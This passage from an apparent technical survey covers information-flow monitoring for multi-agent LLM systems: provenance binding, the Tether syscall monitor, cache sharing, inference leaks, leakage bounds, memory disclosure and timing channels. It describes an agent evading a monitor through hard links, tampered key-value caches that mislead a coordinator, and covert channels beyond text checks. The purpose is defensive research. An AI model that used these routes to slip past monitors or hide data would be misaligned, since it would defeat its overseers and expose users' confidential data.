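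The danger of letting a model decide what to release depends on how much authority it has. If it can only block a release that code or a person would otherwise permit, a mistake may hold up useful work but cannot lift a restriction. A model can also safely choose from a list if the company would accept every option on it. Letting a model release free text on its own is reasonable only when everything it reads is trusted and the company can tolerate an occasional leak, as with a digest that one internal team sends to another. Once outside text has entered the conversation, only fixed code or an authorised person should be able to release confidential data.

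## Which flows does an end-to-end check still miss?

Even if the HR-to-newsletter pipeline has a correct monitor and well-designed release points, HR data can reach the web, because an end-to-end guarantee depends on assumptions that the monitor cannot check by itself.

| Assumption | What can happen without it | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Every source has the right label | someone adds a payroll table without a label, and the monitor treats it as public | give unlabelled sources the strictest label and review the list of sources |
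| The monitor observes every channel | the summary agent writes to a shared folder outside the monitor's view, and the newsletter agent reads it | block any channel the monitor cannot observe |
| The monitor records every dependency | an agent paraphrases a salary table, and the system treats the text as the agent's own | label everything an agent writes with everything it has read |
| The policy says what the company meant | the policy keeps HR records off the web but lets an agent send them to a contractor | state the goals separately and prove that the policy meets them |

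Labelling mistakes alone can undo most of the protection: with naive tool manifests, ChainCaps blocked only about a quarter of attacks.

### Provenance binding and the channels it covers

A tool that extracts text from an image or decodes a file can turn content that a text filter could not read into instructions that an agent follows. Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Defense*, built a defence for this case called provenance binding. It runs in an enforcement layer between the agents and their tools:

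1. When a decoding tool returns a result, the layer labels it untrusted. It signs a record of the result, its label and its inputs with a key that only the layer holds.
2. The layer gives the agent a reference to this record. It also notes in its own ledger that untrusted content has entered the agent's context.
3. Before a critical call, such as a payment or an outgoing email, the layer looks up everything the call's inputs depend on and everything untrusted in the context. It blocks the call if it finds untrusted content that nobody has cleared.

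The layer doesn't rely on the agent's own account of its sources, because a compromised agent could attach a genuine "trusted" record from an unrelated tool and omit the text that prompted the call. When the researchers switched off the ledger, this substitution succeeded because the attached record had a valid signature. When they switched off the signatures instead, the ledger still stopped the substitution, but a remote verifier without access to the ledger accepted a forged record.

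Labels also cross from one agent to another. If agent A sends decoded text to agent B through the layer, B's context becomes untrusted and the layer blocks B's critical calls. If A paraphrases the text and sends it by a route outside the layer, the ledger does not record it. Yocam and colleagues mark this side channel as "not covered". They suggest labelling an agent's output as untrusted whenever its context is untrusted, as Fides already does. The label would then survive a paraphrase, but only if the output passes through the layer. The company still has to close the other routes, for instance by removing the agents' direct network access.

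The guarantee also depends on a complete list of decoding tools, because the layer treats an unlisted tool's results as trusted unless the tool's inputs were untrusted. The attack succeeded when the researchers left one decoder off the list, and the layer blocked legitimate work when they listed a harmless tool by mistake.

In the main test, all 24 attacks succeeded without a defence, 15 succeeded against each of two text filters, and none succeeded against provenance binding. Simple taint tracking also stopped all 24, so the signatures and ledger matter mainly when an agent tampers with labels. The test of ordinary work had only three tasks, and one of them, a payment using an invoice number read from a scan, went through only after an authorised step had cleared that number. The full check takes about 0.7 milliseconds for a call with 100 records behind it. The check covers only actions,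 so a hidden instruction can still distort the summary that a user reads.

### Watching files and processes below the agent

Agents that run shell commands make channels harder to observe. One script can read files, start other programs and contact a server, while the monitor sees only a single command. *Tether*, a system from Google DeepMind and its collaborators, therefore looks below the agent at system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system to open a file or send data. It handles each command in four steps:

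1. Tether runs the command in a disposable layer over the file system, so its changes don't yet reach the real files. A local proxy holds any outgoing request.
2. It translates the system calls into 11 kinds of action, such as read, copy and upload.
3. A policy engine checks these actions against the current labels.
4. If the policy allows them, Tether keeps the changes and releases the requests. Otherwise it discards both.

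Tether keeps one label for each file and another, T, for the agent's context. In simplified form, the main rules are:

```
read f:         T        := T ⊕ label(f)
write g:        label(g) := label(g) ⊕ T
copy f to g:    label(g) := label(f)
```

Copying a file leaves T unchanged because the agent never sees the contents. Suppose an agent uploads a public status report, copies a confidential inventory over it, and then repeats the upload command. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second because the copy changed the file's label. It still blocks the second upload if the inventory passes through several temporary files first.

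The researchers wrote the policy engine in Lean and proved general properties of it. For example, adding a permissive rule cannot override a rule that denies an action. They also proved that the 24-rule policy used in their tests maintains seven invariants in runs of any length, including that secret data never leaves the local machines. This helps with the fourth assumption, because people can review seven short statements more easily than 24 rules with exceptions. Someone still has to choose the right statements and label the right files.

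The proofs begin with the list of actions, so they don't cover the translation of system calls into that list. The researchers tested the translation by generating random file workflows, carrying them out in many ways, and comparing Tether's decisions with the correct ones. They also had an agent try to evade the monitor within the monitor's stated scope. The agent succeeded in 40% of attempts against an early version and in none against the third. The early version's translation missed hard links, which give one file a second name.

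On two benchmarks for coding agents, Tether blocked all 344 in-scope attacks and stopped 4.7% of 1,590 harmless runs. Auto Mode, a monitor in Anthropic's Claude Code that uses a language model to judge commands, caught 91.6% of the same attacks and stopped 9.7% of the harmless runs. The scope included only runs in which Tether could trace every action. Tether cannot yet trace background processes or activity inside a database, though it can block both. *Tether* also classifies 28.2% of runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other as beyond any formal monitor, because judging them requires understanding the content. For example, an agent might add harmful code to a file it is allowed to edit.

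Tether also overestimates flows. If a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second file as dependent on the first. A search through the whole disk therefore counts as reading every secret file on it, and such reads caused 17 of the 74 false alarms. The researchers refined their policy on benchmark runs, so false alarms may be more common in new work. Even at a false-alarm rate of 4.7%, if one run in 1,000 is an attack, Tether would stop about 47 harmless runs for each attack it blocks. The tracing tool also makes commands much slower, and the developers suggest replacing it with a faster one.

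### When agents share a cache instead of text

Agents can communicate without text. *Beyond tokens* (2026) describes latent communication, in which one model passes its internal numerical state directly to another. This state is often the key-value cache, the numbers a language model stores for each token to avoid recomputing them. *KVMARK* (2026) explains that agents built on the same model architecture can pass on the full cache, and the receiver continues as if it had computed the numbers itself.

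Developers have a reason to let agents share caches instead of text. In *When Latent Agents Lie*, Brito and Baquero (2026) tested teams in which each specialist held part of the evidence. Sharing caches raised the proportion of exactly correct answers on 7,405 questions from 24.4% to 45.0%.

A check that reads text has little to inspect in such a system. In a smaller set of 65 questions, each specialist sent the coordinator a short visible statement along with its cache. A verifier could read the statements, but the caches came to about 279 megabytes per question. Replacing part of one specialist's cache with random values made the coordinator get almost every answer wrong, although the visible statement could stay the same. A filter for abnormally large values caught crude changes but missed ones designed to look normal, which cut accuracy from 32.3% to 7.7%.

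Brito and Baquero recommend a signed manifest that ties each cache to its sender, session and visible statement. This check accepted all 774 genuine caches and rejected all 295 altered ones, but it cannot detect a dishonest specialist that signs a harmful cache of its own.

Caches can also reveal private inputs that no agent has put into words. In *LCGuard* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026), an attacker trains a decoder to reconstruct those inputs from the caches. With a small Qwen model and ordinary cache sharing, attacks succeeded 87–89% of the time across four set-ups. LCGuard alters each cache before sending it, which reduced the rate to 22–26% but also lowered helpfulness scores by 0.06–0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. LCGuard learns these alterations by training against its own decoders, so a better decoder might recover more.

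A monitor can still label a cache without reading it, by giving the whole cache the combined label of everything the sender has read. Clearing a cache for release is harder, because neither a person nor a redaction program can meaningfully review hundreds of megabytes of numbers. Where restricted material needs clearance partway through a pipeline, the agents should therefore communicate in text, which a person or program can review.

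### Permitted facts that reveal a restricted one

A check can see every transfer, apply every label correctly and still miss what a recipient works out. The following case adapts an example from Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*. A requester may ask three agents for these facts:

| Agent | Permitted answer |
|---|---|
| Customer records | Customer 17 is John. |
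| Sales | Customer 17 bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test. |
| Insurance | Customer 17 has no diagnosed heart condition. |

The requester can infer that John may be worried about his heart. The company knew the access code 1234 and could write a rule against assembling it, but John's worry isn't stored anywhere, so no source can carry a label for it. A rule against releasing the three facts together would work only if somebody foresaw the conclusion. The monitor also cannot account for what the requester has learned elsewhere. *Agents That Know Too Much* says per-step controls address this kind of leak less than any other outcome.

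Patil and colleagues tested defences in 119 scenarios, about half of them harmless. They gave the requester a correct plan for what to ask, so the tests approximate a well-prepared attacker. Agents running on Qwen3-32B refused 31.1% of sensitive requests when they only reasoned step by step, and 88.8% when they also estimated what the requester already knew and might conclude. Across three models, however, this estimation step lowered success on harmless tasks from 65–76% to 53–62%.

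When the agents instead pooled their histories and any one of them could veto an answer, they blocked 86–90% of sensitive requests and succeeded on 66–70% of harmless tasks. The shared history helps for the same reason an end-to-end record does. The decision still depends on a model's judgement, so these rates are not guarantees.

### Measuring how much leaks along a chain

A label records whether a secret may have influenced an output, but not how much the output reveals about it. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Asif and Mohammadi Amiri, 2026) measures this amount with mutual information, I(O; S), which is the average reduction in uncertainty about a secret S from seeing an output O. It is zero if O and S are independent, and one bit if S is the result of a fair coin toss and O reveals it.

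In their model, agent i receives the previous agent's output, a public input and a secret of its own, Sᵢ, and produces the output Oᵢ. Each agent must keep its local leakage, I(Oᵢ; Sᵢ), at or below a limit εᵢ. The leakage of the whole chain is what the final output reveals about all the secrets together. The theorem assumes that the secrets are independent and that earlier secrets affect later outputs only through what the agents pass on. It states that

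I(O_N; S₁, …, S_N) ≤ 2ᴺ⁻¹ε₁ + 2ᴺ⁻²ε₂ + … + ε_N.

If every agent has the same limit ε, the bound for N agents is (2ᴺ − 1)ε, which is 3ε for two agents and 31ε for five. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri conclude that leakage can grow exponentially along the chain and that the earliest agents matter most.

The theorem gives only an upper limit, so it doesn't establish such growth. A much lower limit holds in the simplest case, where the agents' public inputs are independent of the secrets and of one another. The final output then reveals at most ε_N about the last agent's secret. Even to someone who knows that secret, it reveals no more about the earlier secrets than the previous agent's output did, because processing cannot add information about them. Applying the same argument to each earlier agent limits the total to ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_N, or 5ε for five agents.

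If the public inputs are not independent, the published bound can fail. Let s₁ and s₂ be two secret random bits, and let both agents see the same public random bit k. The operation xor returns 1 if two bits differ:

```
output₁ = s₁ xor k
output₂ = output₁ xor k xor s₂ = s₁ xor s₂
```

Neither agent's output reveals anything about that agent's secret, so both local leakages are zero and the theorem limits the total leakage to zero. Yet the final output reveals whether s₁ and s₂ are equal, which is one bit. The theorem's stated conditions don't rule this case out. The example supports the researchers' broader point that limiting each agent separately is not enough, but the leak comes from the shared input rather than the length of the chain.

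The experiments compared ordinary training with training that penalises local leakage. The reported value is an average estimate for the agents' intermediate outputs, not the chain-wide quantity in the theorem. The table gives the results for LLaMA-7B on medical questions.

| Agents in the chain | Average leakage, ordinary training | Average leakage, with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.06 |
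| 3 | 0.70 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 1.05 | 0.14 |

Average leakage roughly doubled from two agents to five, while the factor in the bound grows tenfold. The penalty lowered success on harmless questions by 6 percentage points at every length. The estimates come from a neural network trained to detect dependence, which can miss some of it, so a low estimate doesn't prove that little leaked.

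### Disclosures that build up over many sessions

Persistent labels such as SPA's keep each stored item restricted, but they don't measure what the items reveal together as the store grows. Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026), in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, simulated this growth over 80 sessions. A language model played users with 24 personal attributes taken from US census data, who asked a support agent for help. The agent either consulted its memory of earlier sessions or did not. In both cases the system saved a summary of every session, and a model later tried to infer the attributes from the full record.

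With all four support models, the record eventually revealed more when the agent used its memory, and the gap generally widened over time. In one example, a user mentions changing shifts, and this goes into the summary. In a later session, the agent assumes that the user works shifts. The user confirms this and adds a detail, which goes into the next summary.

In the first session, users disclosed a specific attribute value in about 14% of their messages, with or without agent memory. In later sessions, once the agent had replied, the rate was 18.5% with memory and 12.1% without. Users cannot easily stop the process, because correcting a wrong guess reveals the right answer.

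An end-to-end check finds nothing to block here, because the user is allowed to tell the agent the information, and the agent is allowed to store it and mention it to the same user. The harm comes later, if someone steals the record or a service with permission to read it learns far more than the user expected. Kaneko and colleagues got the best results by instructing the agent not to state or assume personal attributes. This reduced leakage to about the level of an agent without memory and kept most of the improvement that memory brought to the agent's answers. Filtering what users said, or what the system stored, lost much more of that improvement. But the instruction is only a prompt, so nothing forces the agent to follow it.

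### Timing and termination

Some leaks don't depend on the content of any message. A scheduling assistant might send the same reply in two different weeks but take longer in the week with a confidential interview. Anyone who measures the delay learns something about the calendar. Whether a run finishes can also leak information.

Most proofs exclude timing and termination effects. *PerMIT* (2026), which presents machine-checked proofs about the integrity of agent memory, places both outside its scope. If an agent reads a clock through a tool, the system treats the reading like any other tool result, but the proofs don't cover delays that an outsider measures. *PerMIT* also identifies a storage leak, in which an error message about a full store can reveal how much hidden material the store holds.

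Garby and colleagues note that most information-flow systems tolerate a leak of at least one bit per run through termination. Repeated runs can leak more, as with CaMeL's retry loop. Seventeen runs with two possible outcomes each can distinguish 131,072 values, enough to identify an exact salary in many companies. A system therefore has to limit retries and count refusals across runs. Checking the whole plan in advance, as SPA does, avoids part of the problem.

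Security engineers have long measured covert channels by their capacity, the amount of information they can carry. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) applies this idea to data leaving an agent. Its monitor checks for known sensitive values and also keeps a running total of how much information could have left. This total limits leaks even when a model has encoded a secret in a form that no label or filter recognises.

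Fixed schedules reduce timing leaks but add delay. If the newsletter agent always publishes at 17:00, readers cannot tell how long it worked on a post, though they could still learn something from a missed deadline.
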